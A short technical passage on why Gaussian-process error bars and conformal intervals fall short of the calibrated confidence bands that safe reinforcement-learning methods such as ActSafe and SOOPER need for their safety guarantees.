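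A GP's error bars don't show when B is too small or the kernel is wrong. Held-out measurements can reveal such a mistake, though they can't prove that the band is valid everywhere.

Calibrated intervals also can't simply replace the confidence band in ActSafe or SOOPER. Their safety theorems require a well-calibrated model, while a conformal interval covers only one new outcome or trajectory, on average. In 2021, *Learning Barrier Certificates* described how to obtain a provably well-calibrated dynamics model under data shift as an open question, and used an ensemble as a heuristic instead. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees average coverage when the shift is known, but there is still no band for a neural network that provably holds everywhere at once without an assumption like B.
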